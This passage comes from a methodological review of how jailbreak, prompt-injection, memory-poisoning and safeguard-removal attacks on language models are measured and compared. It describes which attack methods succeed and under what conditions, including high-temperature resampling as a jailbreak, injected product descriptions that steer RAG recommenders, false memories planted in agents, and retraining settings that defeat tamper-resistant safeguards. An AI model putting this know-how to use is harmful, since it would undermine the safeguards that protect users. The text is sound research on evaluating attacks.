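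For a set of requests, the best-of-49 rate also depends on how the successes are distributed across the requests. If a model always answers 20 of 100 requests and never answers the other 80, its average success rate per try is 20%, and so is its best-of-49 rate. If it has a 20% chance of answering each request on each try, the average is the same, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 100%. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives only an upper limit for the set.

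Real results can be far below that limit. In one of the training runs by Hu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command in 3.96% of single tries with the rare string. If every prompt had been equally likely to succeed, 32 tries each would have produced at least one success on about 73% of prompts. The measured share was 20.0%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. Authors have to run a best-of-32 baseline because they can't reliably calculate it from the single-try rate.

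Comparing rates measured over different numbers of tries is most misleading when the rates are low. The smallest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 2.1% of the rare-string prompts. Without the trigger, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of single responses, which would make the triggered rate look at least 35 times as high. But over 32 tries, the trigger-free rate was as high as 1.0%, so the ratio for this agent could be as low as about two. Hu and colleagues report the trigger-free rate both ways, so readers can compare rates over the same number of tries.

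### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison between two attacks with very different budgets. Huang and colleagues had proposed a jailbreak called generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B-Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, which automatically searches for a string to append to the request.

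For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps and then generated one response with the final string. For their own method, they generated eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. A request that the model answered even 1% of the time would very likely have counted as broken. The 58-point gap between the methods therefore reflects both the difference between the attacks and the difference between 1 try and 392. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

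Chouldechova's group then tested whether the settings themselves made the model less safe. They generated 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests with every setting. For Llama 2 13B-Chat, the success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% with nearly all settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose steadily as the settings became more random.

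At higher temperatures, some requests that the model had usually answered became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate. But over 49 tries, a small chance per try becomes a large chance of at least one success, so the best-of-49 rate went up. The settings therefore mattered mainly in combination with many tries. For the smaller Llama 2 7B-Chat, the single-response rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings probably had some effect of their own on that model.

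Even papers that allow the same number of tries can combine the results differently. In some papers, "Top-1" means that at least one of several attack prompts worked for a given request. In the GPTFuzzer jailbreak paper, it means the success rate of the best prompt template across all requests. If one template works on half the requests and another works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

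The baseline has to combine its tries the same way the attack does. If authors try 50 templates and report the best, they should also send the plain requests in 50 separate rounds and report the best round. If the model answers each of 100 plain requests 20% of the time, it would answer roughly 29% of them in the best of 50 rounds by luck alone.

### Plain requests sent fifty times

The large comparison by Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models. Its baseline used one response per plain request, while each jailbreak got about 50 tries. The baseline for Llama 2 7B-Chat was 31%, and the best jailbreak reached 88%, plus or minus four points.

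Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 160 plain requests, 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on that model. The best jailbreak seems to add 57 points when the baseline is a single try per request, but it adds five when the baseline is 50 tries.

The five-point difference is a poor estimate of the jailbreak's effect because the two rates come from different judges. Chouldechova's group expected the judges to agree on most responses but did not measure this. A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, and if the jailbreak ran at an ordinary temperature, its no-attack baseline should too. Raising the temperature and resampling 50 times is itself a simple attack. At 83%, it does about as well as a sophisticated one, which undermines any claim that the sophistication is needed.

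The requests may also have raised the baseline, since the 160 include the question about dating apps and the mild political requests described earlier. Plain resampling might succeed much less often on a stricter set. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a best-of-K result for a new jailbreak show that it clearly beats K plain samples. They also suggest a tougher comparison, the Best-of-N jailbreak, which randomly changes the prompt before each try.

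### CatAttack's combined error rate

The maths attack by Rajeev and colleagues, called CatAttack, shows how a budget mismatch can arise even when the authors do run a baseline. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reports that DeepSeek R1 normally got 1.50% of the problems wrong and that the "combined" rate with the three triggers was 4.50%, three times as high. (Rajeev and colleagues published a revised version in July 2025.)

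The two percentages count different things. The 1.50% is R1's average error rate over ten plain runs of each problem. The combined figure counts a problem if any of the three triggers led to a wrong answer. R1 therefore had three chances to fail in the combined condition, and one in the baseline. If R1 had a 1.5% chance of failing each problem on each run, three plain runs with no trigger would produce at least one error on

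1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

of problems. That is almost the whole reported rate. The paper also tested a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, which had a combined rate of 8.00%, or 2.83 times its normal rate of about 2.8%. Three plain runs could produce up to 8.2%, slightly more than the triggers did.

These are upper limits, because they assume that every problem is equally hard. If R1 always failed the same three or four problems and solved the rest, three plain runs would still give 1.5%, and the triggers would have caused the entire increase.

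Individually, the triggers multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0, which implies rates of about 2.6%, 1.5% and 3.0%. If the errors had all fallen on different problems, the combined rate would have been about 7%. It was 4.5%, so the errors must often have fallen on the same problems. Errors in runs without a trigger probably overlap too. If they overlap to the same degree, three such runs would give a combined rate of roughly 3%, and about half of the apparent increase would remain. This is a rough guess from four rounded numbers.

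Rajeev and colleagues already had ten plain runs of every problem, so they could have made the comparison without new runs by taking these three at a time and counting a problem as wrong if any of the three answers was wrong. They also ran each altered problem six times, but they don't explain how those six runs enter the combined figure. If a problem counted when any trigger worked in any run, R1 had 18 chances to get it wrong, and 18 plain runs could produce errors on up to 24% of problems.

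The per-trigger figures are the fair comparison because each compares one triggered run with one plain run. They suggest that two of the three triggers make R1 somewhat less reliable and that the third has no effect. The smaller model's multipliers were 1.94, 1.24 and 1.24. However, the evidence is limited. A 1.5% rate over ten runs of 225 problems is about 34 errors, and the most effective trigger produced about 40 errors in six runs. Many of these errors were probably repeated failures on the same few problems.

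The paper expresses the change in a way that makes it sound larger. Going from 1.5% to 4.5% is a 200% increase, but the abstract gives it as more than 300%. The released code, *CatAttack* from Collinear AI, where several of the authors work, defines the "attack success rate" as the factor by which errors increase, so a value of 3.0 in its output means three times as many errors, not a percentage. Ratios are useful when the baseline is well measured, but they become very large when it is close to zero. R1 was slightly more affected than the smaller model by the paper's ratios, but less affected in absolute terms, with an increase of 3.0 percentage points compared with 5.2.

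To compare their results with the published figures, readers would have to change the model, the problems and the temperature in the released code's example configuration. The example in Collinear AI's documentation tests GPT-4o on 1,000 GSM8K questions, whereas the paper's experiment tested R1 on 225 problems from another collection. The example also sets the temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs nearly identical, so averaging six of them gives little information about how much the model's errors vary.

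CatAttack's other main result, that the triggers make models write longer responses, also needs a baseline. With a trigger, 28.0% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem. But two responses to the same unaltered problem also differ in length, and the paper gives no figure for how often one is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Anyone with the paired responses can check whether the triggers lengthen responses by also counting how many triggered responses are shorter by that factor. If the triggers had no effect, the two counts would be about equal.

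### When the judge's mistakes cancel out

A baseline can also correct for some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge recognises the same share of real successes (TPR) and wrongly passes the same share of failures (FPR) in both runs, the earlier formula for judge error gives

measured effect = (TPR − FPR) × true effect

When the attack does nothing, false successes raise both rates equally, so the measured effect is zero on average. If the attack works, the judge's mistakes make its effect look smaller. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true effect of 40 points is measured as 32. A reader who knows the TPR and FPR can divide the measured effect by TPR − FPR to recover the true effect.

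The cancellation fails if the judge makes different mistakes with and without the attack. Consider an attack that never works on a model that never complies. Both true rates are zero, and what remains is

measured effect = FPR with the attack − FPR without it

A judge can easily make many more errors on responses to an attack than on responses to plain requests. A model usually meets a plain harmful request with a short, conventional refusal, which most judges recognise. Under attack, it may instead translate the request or give a confident answer full of invented facts. In the translation experiment, for instance, keyword matching counted Vicuna's restatements of the requests as successes, but it would have counted an ordinary English refusal as a failure.

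Chouldechova and colleagues give further examples of judges' errors. They cite earlier research which found that invented or irrelevant content in responses can lead common judges to record false successes, and they suggest that jailbreaks using strings of nonsense characters may produce more of this content. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge counted responses containing only special markers, such as the one that ends a text, as successes, so they filtered those responses out. Judges can also miss real successes. A string-matching judge gave one jailbreak, PAP, a success rate of zero on every model, while another judge gave it a rate as high as 43% on some of OpenAI's GPT models.

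To deal with this, someone has to label a sample of responses from each run by hand and estimate the judge's error rates separately. The true rate for each run is then

α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In an invented example, the judge marks 60% of responses as successful with the attack and 10% without it. It correctly passes 90% of real successes in both runs, but it also passes 30% of failed responses to the attack and 2% of failed responses to plain requests. Correcting for these errors gives success rates of 50% and about 9%. The attack therefore raises the success rate by about 41 points, rather than the 50 points found by subtracting the uncorrected rates.

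A larger attempt budget also makes false successes more common, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. The best judge in one of Mu's tests wrongly passed 5.8% of failures. If such mistakes were independent, a model that never complied would still get at least one "success" in 50 tries on 95% of requests. The real figure should be much lower, because a judge that correctly rejects one refusal will usually reject a very similar one. However, high temperatures make responses more varied and give the judge more unusual text to misread, which is another reason for caution about the 83% for plain requests at temperature 2.0. A careful author would read a sample of the winning responses from both runs, since these determine a best-of-K rate.

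### If the model always refuses the plain request

An author might reasonably object that this comparison is unnecessary for a well-defended model. If the model refuses every plain request, the baseline is zero and the attack's success rate equals its effect, so running thousands of plain requests would waste money.

This objection is sometimes right. In the poisoning experiments of Hu and colleagues, a success had to include a web address that only a poisoned model could know, so the clean models were almost certain to score zero. The objection also holds for attacks that get one try per request. If a model refuses 50 different requests once each, its average compliance rate is probably below 6%. If an attack succeeds on 90% of such requests in one try, it must be responsible for most of those successes.

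If an attack gets more tries per request, 50 refusals are much weaker evidence. They are compatible with a 5.8% chance of compliance per try, and if that chance applied to every request, 50 tries per request would succeed on 95% of them. Llama 2's 50 refusals in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues were misleading in this way. An author using only single responses would need about 15,000 refusals in a row to rule out a best-of-50 baseline above 1%, even assuming that all requests are equally likely to succeed. Sending each of the 50 requests 50 times measures that baseline directly and takes only 2,500 responses.

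Running the baseline usually takes little compute compared with the attack, because it only resends existing text, while an automated attack has to search for its prompts, often through hundreds of steps per request. An author who knows that the model always refuses has presumably tested it, so the baseline run already exists and only needs to be added to the release, with its number of tries and its responses.

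### Blind baselines in privacy research

Research on privacy attacks shows what can go wrong without the right baseline. A membership inference attack is meant to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. If it succeeds, the model has leaked something about that data. Researchers usually test these attacks on a mix of texts from inside and outside the training data, and measure how well the attack separates the two.

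Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate training texts from other texts without using the model. On a range of published test sets, their simple "blind" methods did better than the best reported attacks, because the two groups of texts differed in ways that had nothing to do with the model. In one popular set, for example, the training texts were Wikipedia articles about older events and the others were about events after the model's training, so the dates mentioned in an article could show which group it belonged to.

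An attack's results are evidence of a leak only if they improve on the best guess that somebody could make without access to the model. The published attacks did beat random guessing, which is a weaker baseline that would have been right half the time. They may have detected some real leakage, but nobody could tell from those test sets. Das and colleagues recommended testing on models whose training texts and comparison texts come from a random split of the same collection, which removes the clues that a blind method relies on.

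## Attacks tested on a different system or with different access

A matched baseline shows how much an attack changes the behaviour of the system in the experiment, but the paper's conclusion is usually about a system in everyday use, such as a shopping assistant, and an attacker with limited access to it. The released code may give the attacker much more access. For example, it may put the attacker's text straight into the model's input when the paper's threat model only lets the attacker publish a web page. The attack success rate is then accurate for the setup in the code but may be far too high or too low for the one in the paper.

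### Finding the attacker's access in the code

A reader can find most of these assumptions by following the attacker's text through the program, from the function that writes it to the call that sends it to the model. Four kinds of extra access are common.

| What the paper may deny the attacker | How it appears in the code |
|---|---|
| A guaranteed place in the model's input | The program loads a fixed list of documents and swaps one for the poisoned version, without searching again |
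| Knowledge of the user's question | The function that writes the poisoned text takes the test question as an input |
| The model's weights | The attack computes gradients on the same model that it later tests |
| A system without its usual protections | The program sends no system message, or passes the response to the judge without running the filter |

Code that uses gradients can be consistent with a paper that reports attacking a company's chatbot, because an attacker can compute gradients on a public model and send the resulting prompt to the chatbot. The reader therefore has to check whether the search for the prompt and the final test use the same model. The reader also has to check the default settings, because the code may include a filter that is switched off.

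Reading the code shows that the attack assumes extra access. Measuring how much that access affects the result requires running the attack with and without it.

### Seven attacks on product recommendations

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. A seller could hide instructions in a product description to make the model recommend that product. The strongest published attacks of this kind have reported success rates of around 80%. In a shop, the search would have to find the altered description before the model could read it, but *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests of these attacks gave the description directly to the model.

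Yin and colleagues built a three-stage system from Amazon product-search data. A retriever finds ten products for a shopper's query, and a language model called the reranker sorts them by relevance. Another language model, the generator, sees the top five and recommends three. The researchers used 200 queries with each of two retrievers, one that matches keywords and one that compares meanings. For each query, they attacked the product that the reranker normally put sixth and, in a separate run, the one it put tenth, for a total of 800 targets per attack. Neither product would normally reach the generator, so the no-attack baseline for the full system is zero by design.

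Seven attacks were tested. Instruction override adds fixed text telling the model to abandon its task. CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP use a language model to improve the injected text over several rounds. RAF, SRP and STS use gradients to search for effective tokens, as GCG does.

The researchers first kept the search results fixed, so the attacked product was always among the ten. After they put the altered description into the search index and searched again, products originally ranked tenth stayed in the top ten only 79.9% of the time. Instruction override had the lowest rate, 59.3%, because its added text diluted the words that matched the query. Products originally ranked sixth stayed in more often (88.5%), so the 79.9% figure doesn't apply to poisoned documents in general.

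The next table shows how often the generator recommended the tenth-placed products, averaged over the two retrievers. In the first column, the generator received all ten products directly.

| Attack | Generator only | Reranker added, search results fixed | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11% | 44% | 15% |
| CORE-review | 30% | 55% | 47% |
| CORE-reason | 31% | 50% | 54% |
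| TAP | 78% | 57% | 40% |
| Gradient-based (mean of three) | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated these attacks. TAP's results support this, since its success rate fell by almost half between the generator-only test and the full system. The results for the gradient-based attacks don't support it. The paper reports end-to-end success below 2% for these attacks (although RAF reached 2.5% with the keyword retriever), but they did no better when the generator received the product directly, so the extra stages can't explain their failure.

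The reranker often helped the attacker. In a separate comparison using products in tenth place in the search results, adding the reranker while still passing all ten products to the generator raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points. The injected text caused the reranker to move the product up the list, and the generator favours products near the top. Passing on only the top five then lowered the rate by 4.6 points. Some of the 16.5 points may come from ordinary reranking, because a product in last place can only stay there or move up. All the products in this comparison carried an attack, so the results don't show how many would have moved up without one.

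Across all seven attacks, the average success rate for tenth-placed products was 22.7% in the full system and 21.9% with the generator alone. For sixth-placed products, it was about 33% both in the full system and with fixed search results. Testing on the more realistic full system therefore changed which attacks worked best far more than it changed the average success rate.

These results come from one model family. Qwen3-8B was the reranker, the generator and the model on which the gradient-based attacks ran their searches. The researchers chose it partly because it is vulnerable. An attack that works on one model might fail on another, so a system with two different models could give quite different results. The system also used only product titles and descriptions, while a real shop can draw on ratings and sales, which are harder to fake. The paper gives the length of SRP's search as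 2,000 steps in one place and 1,000 in another, and checking the released code should settle which is correct.

### How much it helps to know the question

For tenth-placed products, CORE-reason was the only one of the seven attacks that clearly did better in the full system than with fixed search results, although CORE-review also did for sixth-placed products. Yin and colleagues explain that CORE-reason's injected text repeats the shopper's query several times, which makes the retriever rank the product higher. The full system doesn't guarantee the product a place in the model's input, but the test still makes the generous assumption that the attacker knows the exact query. A seller can guess popular queries but can't know exactly what each shopper will type. Rewording the query after the attacker has written the text would show how much CORE-reason depends on the exact wording.

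In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the question the attacker knows. They added five poisoned documents per question to a collection of 5,183 scientific documents and counted how often at least one reached the top ten search results. When the poisoned documents contained the whole question, this happened every time. For 162 longer questions, which averaged about eleven significant words, two randomly chosen words were enough in 39.5% of cases and four in 89.5%.

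An attacker who knows only the topic of a question might well guess two of its words, so partial knowledge is a realistic threat. But in a second collection the average question had only 2.5 significant words, so an attacker who knew two of them usually knew most of the question. Sung and colleagues therefore also report the share of each question that the attacker knew. They call their conditions stress assumptions and do not estimate how often real attackers have this knowledge. They also tested only the search results, not whether a model would have obeyed the documents.

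### Missing system messages and filters

Removing a protection does not always help the attack. In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, GCG succeeded less often without the system message, so a reader who finds no system message in the code can't assume that the published success rate is too high.

The effect of a missing filter depends on the attack. Yin and colleagues tested Prompt Guard, a small model from Meta that detects injected instructions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 95.6% against instruction override and zero against TAP and CORE-reason. A test without a filter would greatly exaggerate the danger of instruction override to a system that uses Prompt Guard, but would be about right for the other two attacks.

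After further training on examples of all seven attacks, Prompt Guard detected nearly all of them. But in a realistic mix, with about one product in ten attacked, around 29% of its alarms were false. The test used the same attacks as the training, so the result doesn't show how well Prompt Guard would detect a new one.

### Agents whose memory is already in use

Some AI agents store notes from past sessions and look them up later. An attacker who plants a false note can influence the agent long afterward. Researchers often test this attack on agents that start with an empty memory, so there are no other notes for the agent to retrieve instead.

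*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) re-tested MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants false memories in an agent just by sending queries. The original MINJA paper reported success rates above 70% on most datasets. In the re-test, the attacker tried to make an agent use the wrong patient's record when answering questions about hospital patients. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the memory already held six correct entries, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

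The agent looked up the three memories most similar to each question. With GPT-4o-mini, it usually retrieved correct memories about the same patient instead of the false ones. With Llama, it almost always retrieved a false memory but followed the correct examples. When the researchers raised the number of memories retrieved to ten, the attack's success rate recovered to 38% and 27.27%. The attacker sent four malicious queries in that version, so the memory would have held exactly ten entries, six correct and four false, and the agent may have read all of them. A hospital system with thousands of records could not do that.

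The study is small, with one pair of patients and 50 versions of the malicious prompt. Some results must come from even fewer runs, because 6.67% is not a possible share of 50. It matches 1 success in 15. With only 15 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 30%, though the drop from 62% would still be too large to explain by chance.

A larger experiment by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, suggests the same thing. They planted one malicious instruction in the output of a software tool that an agent used during its first task, then gave the agent up to 59 more tasks. They tested five memory systems, starting with either an empty memory or about 50 harmless earlier conversations. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later task. Each figure covers 124 runs.

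| Memory system | Empty memory | With earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Memora | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| A-MEM | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Letta | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 32.3% | 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 25.0% | 12.9% |

The earlier conversations mainly affected whether the agent retrieved the instruction, and hardly affected whether the memory stored it. Four of the five systems stored it in more than 95% of runs, with or without those conversations. Letta returned the instruction in 55.7% of later tasks when its memory started empty, compared with 7.9% when it already held the conversations. Measuring only storage would not have shown this difference.

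These rates come from runs that each give the attack many chances. Memora's 60.5% corresponds to only 8.4% of individual tasks. One of the attacker's four goals, a positive recommendation of a particular hotel, could also occur without an attack, so a no-attack run would be useful for comparison. The other goals, such as a transfer of $10 to a specified account, are very unlikely to occur by accident.

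The timing of the attack is another assumption. In a separate set of runs, where all the tasks came from one field such as banking, Yang and colleagues moved the instruction from the first task to the middle of the sequence. Letta's rate fell from 50.5% to 11.8%, while Mem0's barely changed (39.8% and 38.7%). An experiment on Letta alone could have suggested that timing is crucial, and one on Mem0 alone that it makes no difference.

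In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

Planting a false memory in a real product can still be easy. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the paper's separate end-to-end tests of attacks on a model's general behaviour, between 41.0% and 73.9% succeeded when the user's later question was related to the false memory, but at most 1.0% did when it was unrelated. A reader should therefore check how closely the test questions in the code match the planted text.

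### Defence tests that give the attacker too little

Code can also give the attacker less than the threat model allows, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. The best-known example concerns models with public weights, which anyone can retrain to remove their safeguards. In 2024, several groups proposed safeguards meant to survive such retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks considered in the paper.

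In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which is meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after retraining. They used the released models and code and stayed within the original threat models, in which the attacker retrains the model. They first reproduced the published RepNoise results with the released code, which always presented the training examples in the same order. They then shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the training settings, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

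TAR is supposed to stop a model from regaining knowledge useful for making biological weapons. The test uses multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. According to the original paper, two of three retraining attacks failed completely and the third brought the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The published numbers were within the range of the new runs, so they were not necessarily misreported. But a single run doesn't test what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model five times and keeping the best result.

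Qi and colleagues noticed that retraining a TAR model caused very large changes in its first few steps, which could ruin the model before it relearned anything. They made the attack succeed consistently with two small changes to the training settings, increasing the number of gentle "warm-up" steps from 30 to 100 and gradually reducing the size of later steps. TAR had made one way of retraining the model difficult but had not removed the knowledge.

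Even the question format affected the score. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the plain questions without any retraining. When Qi and colleagues wrapped the questions in the model's usual chat template, it scored above 45%. The model then replied in full sentences instead of a single letter, so they also changed how they read the answers. The template therefore may not account for the whole difference. A corrected second version of TAR did not have this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions.

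The original TAR paper already reported that LoRA, a form of retraining that needs less compute, largely broke the defence, but it did not emphasise this in its security claims. Readers of such papers therefore have reason to compare the abstract with the full list of attacks as well as with the code.

The later paper *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (ICML 2026) argues that attackers who run a model on their own computers may not need to change its weights. They can change the prompt or the model's internal activity while it runs, which takes far fewer resources. A defence may withstand every kind of retraining and still fail against these methods, so a claim that it resists "tampering" in general needs tests against both.

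### The same name for different models

Code that matches a paper exactly may still test a different system if the paper gives only a model's general name. For the hate-speech task mentioned earlier, Evertz and colleagues re-implemented a published method for detecting hateful tweets. The original paper identified its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three models from the GPT-4 family.

| Model version | Accuracy | Share of hateful tweets found |
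|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.70% | 82.05% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.16% | 41.03% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.45% | 61.54% |

The second version found only half as many hateful tweets as the first. The researchers looked at the models' answers and found that the newer versions used a narrower definition of hate speech. For example, GPT-4.1 labeled an abusive tweet about an unvaccinated person as toxic but not hateful.

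The three models differ more than their shared family name suggests. GPT-4.1 is a separate model, and Evertz and colleagues themselves list gpt-4-0125-preview under GPT-4 Turbo in another experiment. The comparison therefore shows what can happen when researchers report only "GPT-4", but not how much a single model changes between updates.

Their other experiment is a better test of that. They gave models a secret in the system message and tried to extract it with 16 types of attack, making about 1,000 attempts per version. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% on the next. The two versions of GPT-4 differed by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

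Models with public weights have the same problem, because people distribute compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits. Two 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B, from different distributors, had attack success rates of 15.49% and 58.16%. The model name and number of bits would not distinguish these copies, so authors need to identify the exact file.

### What a reader can check after a model is retired

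Once a company has withdrawn a model, nobody can collect new responses from it. If the released data includes the old responses, others can still judge them again, recount the successes and look for missing rows. They can also compare the altered prompts with the originals and run the judge on known failures. The code still shows whether the attacker had extra access, and the logs may show which version produced the responses and when.

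Without access to the model, nobody can run a missing no-attack baseline or measure how much the results vary between runs. One convincing response in the log still supports the claim that the attack once worked, but the reader has to trust that the log is genuine.

Running the attack on a newer model shows whether that model is vulnerable to it, but a failure doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the company may have fixed the weakness since. Authors can plan for this by also testing a model with public weights and recording exactly which file they used. Outsiders can then rerun that part of the experiment for as long as somebody keeps a copy of the file, although the result may not hold for the commercial model.

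### When generous assumptions are legitimate

Researchers often have good reasons to give an attacker more access than most real attackers have. A defence's designer can't be sure what attackers know, and a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against weaker ones. An attack's failure despite generous access is also stronger evidence than its failure in a harder setting. The gradient-based attacks in Yin and colleagues' study almost never worked, even with full access to the model's weights.

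Qi and colleagues compare this with security ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it is tied to specific tools and a specific time, and nobody takes it to mean the safe is unbreakable.

Generous assumptions can also separate the stages of an attack. When poisoned text can affect the model only by reaching its input,

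success rate = share of tasks in which the text reaches the model × success rate when it does

In the *MemoryDojo* runs that began with an empty memory, Letta returned the malicious instruction in 55.7% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 25.7% of those, so both happened in 14.3% of all later tasks. A researcher who puts the instruction straight into the model's input measures only how often the agent carries out the goal once the instruction is there. That is the right test of whether a model follows planted instructions, and it avoids the work of building a whole memory system.

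A low success rate in a realistic system may also be temporary, because attackers can adapt. The attacks that Yin and colleagues tested mostly did not account for the search stage. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier tests for assuming that the poisoned text is already in the model's input, but it also reports that attacks can succeed through realistic retrieval. Relying on the search stage for protection would therefore be a serious risk for designers.

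The paper has to state the assumption wherever it states the result, including in the abstract. "The model follows the planted instruction in 80% of cases when the document is in its input" is a fair claim, but "Poisoned documents control the assistant in 80% of cases" needs a test of the whole system. If the paper makes only the first claim, code that inserts the document directly is not a mismatch.

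Inserting a product directly into the generator's input favors the attacker, but it may not be the worst case. CORE-reason succeeded 31% of the time when the generator received the product directly in tenth place, but 54% in the full system, where earlier stages moved the product up the list. Authors who call direct insertion a worst-case test should at least try several positions before presenting the result as an upper limit.

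## What a matching or failed reproduction shows

Many published jailbreaks work again when somebody else rebuilds them. Much of the evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, whose AI agents wrote the 30 attacks mentioned earlier. For each attack, the researchers took one ASR from the original paper's main results and compared it with their own, matching the model, requests and settings as closely as they could.

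### How closely thirty rebuilt attacks matched

The rebuilt attacks scored an average of 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average understates the differences because higher and lower scores cancel out. The average size of the gap, in either direction, was 5.7 points. The results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it. Eighteen of the 30 attacks came within five points of the published rate, and 24 came within ten.

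Chance could explain many of these gaps. More than half of the rebuilt attacks' success rates are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with tests of 50 requests. If a paper and a reproduction separately drew 50 requests to test an attack that works 85% of the time, their results would differ by nearly six percentage points on average. The difference would be smaller if both used the same requests.

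For three attacks in the published table, the printed gap doesn't match the difference between the two printed rates. For example, an attack called TrojFill fell from 97.0% to 87.5%, a drop of 9.5 points, but the table gives 6.3. Recalculating the gaps from the rates raises their average size to 5.9 points and leaves the +0.26 unchanged, so the mismatch hardly matters here.

### The planner, the coder and the auditor

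Three AI agents share the work. The planner reads the paper, including the appendices, and writes a plan that lists the attack's steps, the exact wording of its prompts, and every setting with its default value. The coder turns the plan into a program and tries it on at least one request to check that it runs. The auditor then compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it. If anything is missing or different, the auditor returns a list of corrections and the coder tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The process took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

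The coder and the auditor have instructions not to read the paper, so the auditor can easily miss a mistake in the plan. Fang and colleagues tested how much the plan matters by using a different model, Kimi K2.5, as the planner. The ASR of GTA, an elaborate multi-turn attack, fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, it was 94%. A team that had used only the Kimi planner could have reported that GTA didn't reproduce, when the fault was in the team's own plan.

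When a paper and its code conflict, it matters which one the agents follow. According to the main text, they first follow the plan drawn from the paper, then the requirements of the shared software framework, and use the authors' code only to settle what the paper leaves open. The instructions in the appendix give the code more authority. They call it the "gold standard" and tell the auditor to treat a conflict with it as a fault unless the paper clearly overrides it. For a later repair step, they make the code the source of truth.

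A rebuilt attack may follow the code in places where the paper describes something else. If its attack success rate matches the published one, that supports the method in the code, but the paper's description could still be wrong. Testing the description requires a version built from the text alone.

### What the text leaves out

Fang and colleagues built such versions for five attacks that had public code. The mean ASR was 66.5% when the agents had only the paper and 86.3% when they also had the code. The papers reported a mean of 77.0%.

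The benefit of having the code varied greatly between attacks. For EquaCode and ABJ, two comparatively simple attacks, the code added about five percentage points. For GTA it added 48.6, so the agents reached only about half of the published 100% from the text alone. The missing pieces were mostly defaults and supporting details, such as longer descriptions of the roles the model should play and strict rules for its output format. A reader could understand the idea in the GTA paper and still build a much weaker attack.

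A reproduction that scores higher isn't necessarily more faithful, though. The versions built with code exceeded the published mean by about nine points, while those built without it fell short by about ten. In the per-attack figures, the version built without code seems to have come closer to the published rate for four of the five attacks, all but GTA. Fang and colleagues attribute SATA-MLM's 20-point excess partly to stronger retries, which can change the number of attempts allowed.

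### Limits of a matching score

The system checked low scores more thoroughly than high ones. If a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points too low, another agent searched for differences from the original and patched the program. The system kept the patch only if the score didn't get worse. Six attacks went through this repair, which reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Four attacks scored more than ten points too high, but the system didn't run a similar check on them.

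The repairs improved six attacks by an average of 8.6 points, which raises the average gap over all 30 by about 1.7 points. Without the repairs, the average gap would still have been small, at around −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

A reproduction can also match the published rate despite errors. Half of the published rates were 90% or higher, and a reproduction of a strong attack may score near 100% even if some of its details are wrong. Three of the papers had used human judges, whom Fang and colleagues replaced with GPT-4o, so a match on those papers could come from errors that cancel out.

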